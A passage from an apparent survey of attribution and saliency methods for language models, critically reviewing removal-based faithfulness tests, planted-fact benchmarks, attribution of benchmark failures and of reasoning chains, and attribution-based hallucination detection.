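The theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues and by Günther and colleagues concern what a score guarantees across a rich class of models. A trained model is one member of that class and may be much better behaved than the functions in the proofs. A gradient is informative, for example, if the model's output is known to change smoothly near the input. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend supplying evidence of this kind with an explanation, though they consider explanations without it still useful as heuristics for debugging. For text, ContextCite provides some such evidence by comparing predicted and actual results on held-out removals. This comparison shows whether the scores predict the effect of deleting sentences from a particular prompt, but not the effect of rewriting them.

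A specific question can also be put to the model directly. To find out whether an applicant's name affects a hiring recommendation, one can replace the name and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the general strategy for a single numerical feature. Suppose the output is zero at the input, and one wants to know whether it changes by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit, a change of size ε must leave it different from zero over a stretch about 2ε/L wide. A randomly chosen test point lands in that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so n test points detect the change with probability

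1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and they never raise a false alarm. If a single point has a 10% chance of success, 22 points detect the change 90% of the time. Shapley values and integrated gradients offer no such guarantee, even when one knows L.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features that needs about 20,000 runs. Direct testing therefore works best for a narrow question with few alternatives, such as a list of names. The tester has to think of the question first, and can use scores to help choose which of a thousand words to try replacing.

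Scores may correlate with errors even though they don't logically imply them. Whether they correlate depends on how often each of the four cases from the start of this section occurs. The invented counts below are for 100 answers on each of two tasks.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the passage, right | 60 | 30 |
| Uses the passage, wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Ignores the passage, right | 15 | 45 |
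| Ignores the passage, wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Share right when the passage scores high | 92% | 60% |
| Share right when the passage scores low | 43% | 90% |

In task A, the documents are reliable and the model has learned little about the subject, so a low score suggests that the answer is wrong. In task B, the model has learned the subject well and many of the documents contain errors, so a low score suggests that the answer is correct. If a detector were tuned on task A, most of the answers it flagged on task B would be correct. Both patterns are consistent with the theorems, so only measurement on the task at hand can show which one applies.

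## Tests of whether the scores match what the model does

Before anyone uses scores to look for errors, it is worth checking that they describe the model at all. The standard check is to remove the tokens with the highest scores and see how much the output changes, or to keep only those tokens and see how much of the output survives. ERASER, the benchmark that also compares explanations with human annotations, established two measures of this kind. With p as the probability of the answer,

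comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the top tokens),

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(top tokens alone).

If the scores are faithful, comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency should be close to zero. The tester decides how many tokens count as "top", often a fixed share such as 20%.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with probability 0.78. Suppose an explanation scores "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest. With these two words alone the probability is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06, which looks excellent. But the probability is 0.50 even for an empty review, and another pair of words might have scored just as well.

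A deeper flaw is that deletion leaves broken text, which can change the output even if the model did not rely on the deleted words. Comprehensiveness still counts that change as evidence for the explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that unnatural text can trigger other behaviour, such as a refusal to answer, and that removing a single comma can change a model's output.

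The test also favours scores that were computed by removing words. For example, deleting "good" from the earlier "not good" review would confirm the word's removal effect of −1 but not its Shapley value of +0.5, which is equally correct.

### Comparing the top words with random words

Basu and Chakraborty respond to these flaws in two ways. They compare the top tokens with random sets of the same size, which leave similarly broken text, and they run the test with two ways of removing words. One is deletion. The other, retrieval infill, keeps the text at its original length by filling the gaps with tokens from other examples, excluding tokens that give away a label. The test works as follows:

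1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, and delete or replace the rest.
2. Compute how much of the model's preference for its answer remains: (p(kept tokens) − p(empty text)) / (p(full text) − p(empty text)).
3. Repeat this for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens.
4. Report the win rate, the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats.

Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55–60% weakly faithful, 50–55% near-random and anything below 50% anti-faithful. Their film example comes out like this:

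| | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Share of the preference that remains | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

The first share is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79, and the explanation beat 46 of the 50 random sets. With replacement, half as much of the preference remains, although the model and the explanation are the same. The paper labels the second result "weakly faithful", but 68% counts as faithful on the paper's own scale. Gradient scores from Llama 3.1 ranked "a" first in this phrase, and that choice had a win rate of 0% with both ways of removing words.

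The full study covers seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks in English: judging the sentiment of short film reviews, judging the sentiment of long ones, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting news by topic. It uses two kinds of score, attention weights and gradients, so there are 56 combinations of model, task and score for each way of removing words.

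With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 settings. Fourteen of these used gradients, which Basu and Chakraborty found often scored function words at the start of a text highest. "Worse than random" is too strong for some of the 18, since nine had win rates between 45% and 50%. Ties also count as losses, which lowers the win rate on short texts, where a random set may contain the same tokens as the explanation. Other failures are clear, such as the 29.5% win rate of GPT-2's gradients on the inference task. Gradients reached 97.2% on that task with Llama 3.1, so a method that works for one model can fail for another.

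Changing how words are removed sometimes reversed the verdict. These are win rates for attention weights:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The first row shows the largest difference, 44 points. Gradients scored about 83% in that setting with either way of removing words, so attention comes out slightly ahead with deletion and far behind with replacement. Most differences were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 points in favour of deletion across the 21 settings with short texts. Replacement gave higher win rates on the long reviews for four of the seven models, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves very little readable text. In five of the 28 attention settings, the choice between deletion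 and replacement moved the result across the 55% line.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation. They contrast this with F-Fidelity, a 2025 framework that first fine-tunes the model on altered inputs so that such inputs no longer disturb it. This keeps the disturbance from distorting the test, but the result then describes the fine-tuned model rather than the one in use.

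The wording of the instructions matters too. For short reviews with GPT-2, the attention win rate was 73% with a standard prompt and 43% with a minimal one. GPT-2 classified only 52% of the reviews correctly with the standard prompt and 59% with the minimal one, so its predictions may have depended little on the reviews.

LIME and integrated gradients did not do clearly better. Basu and Chakraborty tested them, along with attention and gradients, on BERT using five datasets. In 17 of the 20 combinations of method and dataset, no individual explanation was significantly better than random. This overstates how badly the methods did, because with 100 random sets and about 500 examples, after correction for multiple tests, no explanation can count as significant unless roughly a tenth of them do.

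On the inference task, at least, the fact that an explanation looked right to people was no evidence that it was faithful. Human annotators had marked the words that justify each label, and Basu and Chakraborty measured how far the explanations' top tokens overlapped with those words, using three models and 351 to 493 examples per setting. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was between −0.02 and 0.03. Samples of this size would probably reveal a correlation of 0.14 or more but could miss a weaker one.

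Random scores also exposed a fault in a gentler removal test, which treats each score as the probability of keeping a token and blanks out the tokens it doesn't keep. Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do well in this test just by giving every token a high score. On long film reviews with Llama 3.1, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089 (higher is better in this test).

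Huang and Chan fix this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. Averaged over five datasets, random scores then came last for sufficiency on both models they tested. But for comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight methods on Llama, including attention weights. On short reviews with Llama, most methods had an advantage in the sufficiency test only when at least half the words remained. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs context to do the task or because the methods rank the top words badly.

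### When the model already knows the answer

Better replacement words don't fix a removal test if the model doesn't need the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise this objection to removal tests in general. A model that can answer from memory may give the same output whatever the test removes, and a model may keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment is gone.

How serious the objection is depends on how the model used the complete prompt. In the earlier example, the model may have recalled "Canberra" from memory without using the sentence about Parliament. If so, a high score for the sentence is wrong and the test correctly rejects it. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this reading. But the model may instead have copied "Canberra" from the sentence, and recalled it from memory only when the sentence was removed. In that case the sentence did produce the answer,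 but the test can't detect this because the model gives the same answer without it.

A tester can check whether the model could answer from memory by asking the question without the document. Using a fact that the model cannot have learned is safer still.

### Tests in which the right scores are known

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in pages of unrelated prose and ended the prompt by asking for the password. After the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered correctly, they computed scores for the token "Yin". They then measured the share of the total score that fell on the instructions, the password sentence and the question, which ideally would be 100%.

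The paper tested six or seven popular methods (it gives both counts), including gradient norms, input times gradient, attention rollout and TokenSHAP. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the score fell on the irrelevant text. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than giving every token the same score. At 10,000 tokens, more than 90% of the score fell on irrelevant text. In the paper's example, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

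The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because a small error per token adds up over a long text. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens are relevant and together receive 10% of the score. Each then gets 0.1% on average, while each of the other 9,900 gets about 0.009%. The relevant tokens would still score about eleven times as high on average, and a reader who looked only at the highest scores might find the password easily. The measure is lenient in another respect, since a method that highlighted only the question and missed the password would get a perfect result. Even with these caveats, a highlighted word in a long document means very little if the method gives all tokens nearly equal scores, as some did.

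Zhang and colleagues propose a method that adds an adjustable boost to the attention each token receives. It searches for the smallest set of boosts that makes the chosen output more likely, and uses their sizes as scores. The idea came from a prompt with three conflicting passwords, from which the model chose the first. Boosting attention to the second raised that password's probability from about 14% to about 40% and changed the answer. In their tests, the method was 10 to 30% more accurate than older methods, and they also used it to edit prompts. However, the password experiment also shows that a boost can make the model use a sentence it otherwise wouldn't use, so a large effect doesn't prove that the sentence influenced the original answer.

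*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tests scores on shorter texts. The team took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For instance, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The team trained variants of BERT to recognise which version a sentence was. Only the gendered words differ between versions, so the other words carry no information about the label. The measure is the share of the total score that falls on the gendered words. If a four-word sentence begins with its two gendered words and the scores are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1, the result is 0.9. A method isn't penalised for ignoring the second gendered word, since the model may need only one.

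In one dataset, Wilming and colleagues changed only the words that refer to the sentence's subject. Most methods gave these words less than a quarter of the score. The share was often higher in a second dataset, in which they changed every gendered word. Integrated gradients did best among the eight methods on all the BERT models and consistently beat random scores. But no method matched the covariance between each word and the label across the dataset, a simple statistic computed without using the model.

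That comparison favours the statistic, because the benchmark defines the correct words by their association with the label rather than by what the model uses. Suppose a classifier adds 4 points to its "female" score for "she", subtracts 4 for "he" and adds 1 for "kitchen". It correctly classifies every sentence about a kitchen that includes one of these pronouns, but "kitchen" still affects its output. A faithful explanation of "she in the kitchen" would attribute a fifth of the score to "kitchen", which the benchmark would count as an error.

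Wilming and colleagues found signs of such leftovers from BERT's original training. The scores improved when they also retrained or adjusted the layer that turns tokens into numbers. They attribute the improvement to the removal of gender bias, though retraining that layer changes much else about the model. They acknowledge that a developer who sees a high score on an irrelevant word therefore can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or somewhere else.

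Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tried to remove anything a model could learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of commas and full stops, and assigned the labels at random. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each, and the models did no better than chance. Since no position or symbol predicts the label, the highest score should fall on each of the 20 positions about equally often.

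When ModernBERT was tested on commas and full stops, plain gradients strongly favoured the first token. Kamp and colleagues measured how far the top positions were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found a distance of 0.66 for plain gradients, 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for LIME. Integrated gradients instead favoured full stops over commas. ModernBERT was generally less prone than BERT to favour particular positions, but more prone to favour particular symbols.

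A model trained on random labels can still depend on the first token of its input by accident, and a method that showed this would be right. But the methods differed even when they explained the same trained model, so the model cannot be the only cause. Kamp and colleagues also ran the standard removal tests, but both measures were close to zero for all six methods because the output hardly changed whichever tokens were removed. The tests therefore did not reveal the problem with plain gradients. This limits their use for models that have learned little, though it doesn't show that they fail on models that have learned a task well.

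A second experiment used real language and models that recognised texts describing causes and effects almost perfectly. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences of the same kind in all six possible orders. If one sentence mattered most regardless of its position, the top-scored word would appear equally often in the first, second and third sentences. With BERT, it appeared somewhat more often in the last sentence. With ModernBERT on texts that did describe causes, the distance from an even spread was 0.11 for a method that estimates Shapley values and 0.01 for LIME.

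### Disagreement between methods

Such preferences help explain why two methods often highlight different words in the same input. In the film example, attention pointed to "gorgeous" and "seductive" while gradients pointed to "a". The difference can also be large across a whole dataset. Basu and Chakraborty found that, with one prompt for the inference task, GPT-2's attention weights beat 96% of random sets and its gradients beat 24% for the same predictions.

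No method is reliably the best choice in every setting. Attention did better than gradients on short reviews in Basu and Chakraborty's study, integrated gradients did best on BERT in GECOBench, and no method consistently beat the others in Huang and Chan's sufficiency test.

Another option is to trust the majority of methods, and Kamp and colleagues found some support for this. In all six combinations of artificial dataset and model, the method whose top positions differed most from those of the other methods was also furthest from an even spread. For symbols, this was true in four of the six. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a method that is far from five others must also be far from an even spread if those five are close to it. The majority can also be wrong, as in the password test, where every method gave a large share of its score to the irrelevant text.

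Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as removal effects and Shapley values do. Scoring larger units, such as phrases, may reduce the other disagreements. Kamp and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which methods favoured different kinds of word, such as nouns or punctuation, but often picked out the same phrase.

### Training a model to read a blank

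*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, argues that these problems all arise because models aren't trained to make post-hoc scores meaningful. Ordinary training never teaches a model how to handle a missing word, so its output when a word is removed is unreliable. Gradients can be computed without removing a word, but they match the effect of removing it only if the model's output changes almost linearly between the inputs with and without the word, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this either.

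Guide Labs therefore sets two conditions for faithful scores. The change that the scores predict must match the change one observes, within a stated tolerance:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance.

The altered inputs must also resemble the model's training data. Basu and Chakraborty ran a small test with GPT-2 on 100 short reviews. Attention had a win rate of 60% when they deleted the other words and 13% when they replaced them with a placeholder symbol. GPT-2 had never learned to treat such a symbol as missing text.

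Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, by replacing a varying share of the tokens in a text with a mask symbol and having the model predict the originals. The model thus learns that a mask means a position holds no information. Guide Labs also masked users' prompts when it trained the model to follow instructions, so that masked words in a prompt would be familiar too. To score a prompt, Guide Labs uses integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline instead of a vector of zeros.

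The argument for using the mask as the baseline is convincing for single masked words, but weaker for the scores that Guide Labs computes from it. Training included masks and words, but not the blends of the two that integrated gradients pass through. The paper also defines a word's importance as the effect of replacing it with the mask, and integrated gradients measure something else whatever the baseline. The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods still applies. With Steerling-8B, one could instead mask each word in turn and record the change, which would take one run per word.

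The evidence that Guide Labs reports is mostly about Steerling-8B's concept layer, not its input scores. The model passes its predictions through this layer of concepts, most of which were learned without labels and some of which have names, such as topics or writing styles. Guide Labs reports four measures of how well the layer works, including its share of the final prediction, which is 89%. None of the four tests whether the input scores predict what happens when a word is masked, so the case for those scores rests on how the model was trained. Running the ICE test on Steerling-8B, using masks to remove words, would be a natural way to check them.

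This remedy also requires replacing the existing model. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 and 27.9% for the older Llama 2, both of similar size. Guide Labs trained it with much less computation than most of its competitors, so the gap to Llama 3 doesn't show how much interpretability alone lowers performance. Fine-tuning an existing model on masked inputs takes less computation, an approach Guide Labs credits to a 2024 paper by Madsen and colleagues. Guide Labs expects this to give weaker guarantees than masking throughout training.

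## Tracing wrong answers on benchmarks back to the prompt

Most of the tests so far used planted sentences or simple classification tasks. Developers are more likely to want to explain ordinary mistakes, such as an ignored instruction or a program that fails on some inputs. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures on four standard benchmarks and tried to explain them with importance scores.

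### Reducing a wrong answer to two tokens

A benchmark marks a whole answer as wrong, but a contrastive score needs two tokens to compare. Tan and colleagues find them as follows:

1. Find the first token that takes the answer off course. Four language models each propose one, and human annotators check the cases where at least two models agree.
2. Find an alternative token that puts the answer back on course when it replaces the wrong one. Candidates come from the model's ten most likely tokens at that point, then from the ten of a larger model in the same family, and finally from the annotators.
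3. Keep the case only if the wrong token's logit is more than 1 above the alternative's, which means the model considered it at least 2.7 times as likely.
4. Use AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, to divide this logit difference among the tokens of the prompt and of the answer so far.

Tokens with positive scores pushed the model toward the error, and tokens with negative scores pushed it toward the alternative. The models belong to the open Qwen3 family, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

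| Benchmark | Task | Model that failed | Failures | Usable | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions about form | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent in simulated apps | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The models identified the wrong token fairly reliably. On the three benchmarks with reported figures, at least two of the four models chose tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89% of cases, and annotators approved 86% to 97% of these choices.

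Finding the alternative was much harder, and about two thirds of all failures on IFEval and GAIA2 dropped out because no token met the condition in step 2. In the remaining cases, roughly 200 in all, changing one token would have let the model finish the task correctly. No such token exists when a model can't solve a problem at all or goes wrong gradually over several sentences. The patterns below therefore describe only mistakes that one token would fix, and they may be rare among other failures.

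The exact choice of alternative seems to matter less. Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same.

### Too little weight and too much

One IFEval prompt asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma, where "and" would have followed the rule. The word "commas" in the prompt should have a negative score because it is the reason not to write one. Its score is clearly negative in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B, a pattern Tan and colleagues call underweighting a relevant token.

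A model can also do the opposite and give too much weight to an irrelevant token. An EvalPlus task asks for a function generate_integers(a, b) that returns the even digits between two numbers in ascending order. One example in the prompt has a = 8 and b = 2, so the loop must start from the smaller number. Qwen3-0.6B writes "for num in range" and continues with "(a" instead of "(min", so the loop never runs when a is larger. The "(a" in the function's first line has a high positive attribution score, as if the model had copied it. Its score is much lower in Qwen3-8B.

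Underweighting was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Of 20 IFEval cases, 70% involved only underweighting, 25% involved both underweighting and overweighting, and 5% involved only overweighting. Overweighting was more common in code and agent tasks.

In the comma example, the model may have misread the instruction rather than underweighted it. In a comparison of methods on the same case, Tan and colleagues report that AttnLRP gives high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". If those scores are positive, the instruction pushed the model towards the comma, perhaps because mentioning commas makes them more likely.

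When the scores on the input suggested no explanation, Tan and colleagues built an attribution graph, which traces how relevance passes between tokens from layer to layer. In one case, the model had to repeat a request and then suggest two names in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", a word from the instructions. The brackets in the prompt had large negative scores, yet "First" still finished 5.25 logits ahead. The graph showed that the brackets were ahead at layer 16 and that "First" gained more in the later layers, but it didn't explain why.

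Many MATH errors remained unexplained even with a graph. After "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4", for example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. No word in the prompt explains a miscalculated power. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons.

The labels are uncertain. Before two annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on the pattern in 39% of 18 IFEval cases, 40% of five MATH cases and 58% of 12 EvalPlus cases. Two people assigning IFEval labels at random, in the same proportions as the final labels, would agree more than half the time. After the discussion, agreement rose to 83% on 24 EvalPlus cases, but the paper doesn't report agreement after discussion for the other benchmarks.

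The idea of too little weight is also problematic. The scores roughly add up to the logit difference, which is positive in every selected case, so the tokens that favour the correct alternative are always outweighed, whatever caused the error. An annotator who knows the right answer can usually find a relevant word whose score could have been more negative. Even the brackets in the "First" example had too little weight in this sense, though the annotators recorded that the input scores did not explain that case.

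### Masking the words behind the error

Tan and colleagues also tested the scores on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with another version of LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients, which failed in two cases.

The difference between LRP and gradients suggests that the LRP scores identify words that contribute to the model's error. The paper calls the result a "fix rate", but the model's new first choice may still be wrong. Tan and colleagues also report no comparison with randomly masked tokens, so it isn't clear how often masking any part of the prompt would change the model's choice.

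The masking test provides little support for the most common diagnosis, that the model underweighted an instruction, because masking removes words that make the error more likely. An underweighted instruction makes the error less likely, but not by enough to prevent it. To test this diagnosis, one would have to strengthen the instruction and see whether the error disappears.

### Larger models and later training

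Tan and colleagues then tested Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval cases with the same pairs of tokens. The larger models ranked the correct alternative higher in most cases, and their total scores were more negative. The instruction's own score was zero or slightly positive in the 0.6B model but clearly negative in the larger ones. In the cases that a larger model still got wrong, the scores hardly differed between models.

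The paper presents this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But part of the result follows from arithmetic. When a model gives the correct token the higher logit, the logit difference is negative, so scores that roughly add up to it must be negative overall. The changes in individual scores are more informative. The fall in the instruction's score is consistent with the rule having more influence on larger models, but the scores for the task description and the answer so far also fell.

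The selection of cases also favours the larger models. If a smaller and a larger model are equally good but make different mistakes, the larger one will look better on prompts chosen because the smaller one failed. A fair comparison would also include prompts on which the larger model failed and the smaller one succeeded.

The same concern applies to the study of training. Tan and colleagues took IFEval failures of Olmo-3-7B-Think after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They followed these failures through twelve later versions of the model, and the preference for the wrong token fell steadily. The largest change in scores came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mostly in the task description and the answer so far, while the instruction's score fell more gradually. Some of the early drop could come from selection, since the examples were chosen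 because the model failed them at step 1,000. Choosing failures at step 2,000 and looking back at step 1,000 would show how much of the drop selection explains.

### Whether the patterns could predict an error

All the cases are failures, so they can't show whether the patterns distinguish failures from successes. Suppose the word "commas" has a score near zero in 70% of the cases where the model breaks the rule. If the score is also near zero in 70% of the places where a comma was likely but the model produced another token, a near-zero score doesn't help predict failure. One could check this by computing the same logit difference at those places, with the comma as the wrong token and the token the model produced as the alternative.

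*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why such controls matter. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper points out that attribution methods can also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, and argues that every finding should be compared with the result of the same analysis on such a network. When people read the heat maps, a simple version of this control would be to mix in maps from randomised models and from correct answers, without telling the annotators which are which.

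Attention data suggest that models can fail a task without neglecting their instructions. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) compares successful and failed answers to mathematics tasks with added constraints. Across seven models, attention to the constraint was higher in the failed answers, especially near the end. Attention is a doubtful measure of influence, and getting the mathematics wrong is a different failure from breaking the constraint. Still, a rule that flagged answers with little weight on the instructions would miss these errors.

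Two other studies do include correct answers, and they use graphs of the model's internal computation instead of scores on the prompt alone. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compares 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per dataset and finds that the graphs of correct answers are deeper and draw more evenly on the evidence. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues trained a classifier on features of such graphs to flag wrong reasoning steps. In one arithmetic case, the classifier's judgement pointed to a weak internal signal for multiplication, and strengthening that signal corrected the step. Internal attribution patterns can therefore carry information about errors, at least on the tasks studied.

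Tan and colleagues' own graphs were less promising. In 23 cases that the input scores had not explained, they grouped the graphs by how relevance grew across layers and, separately, by where it came from. The two groupings agreed no better than chance, and no clear types of failure emerged. (With 23 cases, only large differences would be visible.)

Their method also can't make predictions as it stands, because someone must already know which token is wrong and what should replace it. A predictor would have to compare the model's two most likely tokens at each step without knowing which is right, using a rule fixed in advance and tested on new answers.

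### When the model reasons before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Tan and colleagues switched this off except on GAIA2, to make errors easier to locate. When they switched it on for 21 IFEval cases, 16 kept the same labels, four had a different wrong token or alternative, and one answer never ended. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) adds a reason for caution by linking written reasoning to reduced attention to a prompt's constraints.

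Reasoning text creates a more basic problem for attribution. The prompt gets little credit for an answer that the model can derive from its own text, as in the earlier example of an age that followed from a birth year. The reasoning correctly gets a high score, but the user wanted to know where the reasoning came from.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by applying AttnLRP to Qwen3-8B's correct answers on a task that required finding several facts scattered through a long text. The share of the attribution score that fell on the model's written reasoning grew from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. The proportion of key prompt tokens that ranked in the top-scoring tenth of the prompt fell from 26% without written reasoning to under 10% with it.

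The natural remedy is to explain the reasoning as well and chain the results together. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this for any underlying scoring method. They score each generated sentence against everything before it, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. If a(p→t) is the resulting direct share of p in t, then

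total(p→t) = a(p→t) + sum over generated sentences r between p and t of a(r→t) × total(p→r).

Suppose an answer gets 0.1 of its score from prompt sentence A, none from prompt sentence B and 0.9 from one sentence of reasoning. The reasoning sentence in turn gets 0.2 of its score from A and 0.8 from B. The total for A is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the total for B is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Judging by the direct scores alone, B would seem irrelevant, even though most of the influence came from it.

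Walker and Ewetz tested this on school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured the proportion of relevant sentences whose share of the score was within 50% of an equal share. The chained scores did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. For instance, chaining raised the proportion from 26% to 44% for removal scores on Llama 3 8B. The chained scores also did better in all 80 removal tests in the paper's main tables, although often by small margins.

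Multiplying shares can still assign credit wrongly. If a reasoning sentence takes a name from A and a number from B, and the answer uses only the number, A gets part of the credit anyway. Dropping negative scores is a bigger problem for studying errors. Walker and Ewetz drop them because chained negative scores oscillate and cancel out, but a word like "commas" matters because it should count against the wrong token.

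Chaining also takes a lot of computation, since every generated token needs its own explanation. Pan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients can take over ten hours for a response of 5,000 tokens. Their method, FlashTrace, combines the internal vectors of all the tokens to be explained and processes them in one pass. It then repeats the pass with the reasoning as the target, weighted by the scores from the previous pass. It ran more than 130 times faster than existing methods. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) argues that a few such passes still assign too much credit to the reasoning. Its method, for models that read images and text, sums over all paths instead.

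In long conversations with agents, the same problem can make attribution point to the wrong message. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each of the agent's messages back through the messages before it. On TauBench, one of its two sets of agent conversations, this raised the share of original source messages found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid chaining by explaining the whole response at once. Their target is the summed log-probability of every token in the reasoning and answer. They run the model on the original prompt and again with the prompt tokens of interest masked, while the response stays fixed. At each operation inside the network, they replace the gradient with the slope between the two runs,

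slope = (output with prompt − output with mask) / (input with prompt − input with mask).

These slopes reproduce the actual change, so the scores keep their signs and add up exactly to the measured difference. When two changing quantities multiply each other, the method splits their joint effect equally. In the earlier "not good" formula, that gives +0.5 for "good" and −2.5 for "not", the same as the Shapley values.

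In a removal test on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace scored best on 10 of 13 tasks. On MATH it scored 0.23, against 0.35 for FlashTrace and 0.37 for AttnLRP, where lower is better. The test somewhat favours DeltaTrace because both mask tokens in the same way and measure the same target. On retrieval tasks with eight requested keys, the tenth of the prompt that DeltaTrace ranked highest contained only 14% of the relevant text, though this was the best result among seven methods.

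If a 500-token response contains one wrong number, an attribution for the whole response mostly explains text that was fine. One can explain only the wrong number, but that number may already appear in the model's reasoning, and then the reasoning gets the high attribution score rather than the prompt.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead measure how much each reasoning step depends on the prompt and on every earlier step. They remove one unit at a time and record how the probability of each later step changes, so the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of units. Across four models, the prompt's influence was high at the start, then fell, and usually rose again between the middle and about four fifths of the way through the reasoning. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the question to check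 its answer. They have not yet tested this interpretation or whether the pattern differs between right and wrong answers.

All these methods keep the written reasoning fixed, so their scores can't show whether the model would have reasoned differently and reached another answer if the prompt had lacked a sentence. Regenerating the reasoning after each change can show this, but it takes far more computation. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of resampling, among other methods, and found that sentences that state a plan or backtrack from an earlier idea tend to have the most influence on what follows.

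Like the influence of the prompt, the influence of a passage in the model's reasoning does not measure correctness. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) warns that a passage with a negative score, which makes the correct answer less likely, may be a wrong attempt that the model needed to make before it found the right approach.

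## Detecting unsupported answers from attribution patterns

Tan and colleagues knew in advance which answers were wrong, but a detector has to judge new answers without that knowledge. Most detectors based on attribution assume that if an answer comes from a document, the document should influence it. Weak or unusual influence would then suggest that the answer is unsupported. A detector is only worth running if it does better than the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain.

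### Hallucinations in machine translation

Researchers first tried the idea on translation systems. Translation suits it well because everything in a translation should come from the source sentence, whereas a model can often answer a question from memory. The typical hallucination in translation is a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which misspelling a few words in an English sentence about elections led to a Chinese output about administrators' right to delete comments.

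Some studies found that translation models largely ignore the source sentence when they hallucinate. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports this for hallucinations provoked by inserting an unknown token into the unfinished translation. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) flagged the most severe hallucinations by checking whether the source had little influence on the translation, which roughly doubled earlier detection results. Using a separate model to compare the meanings of the source and the translation worked even better.

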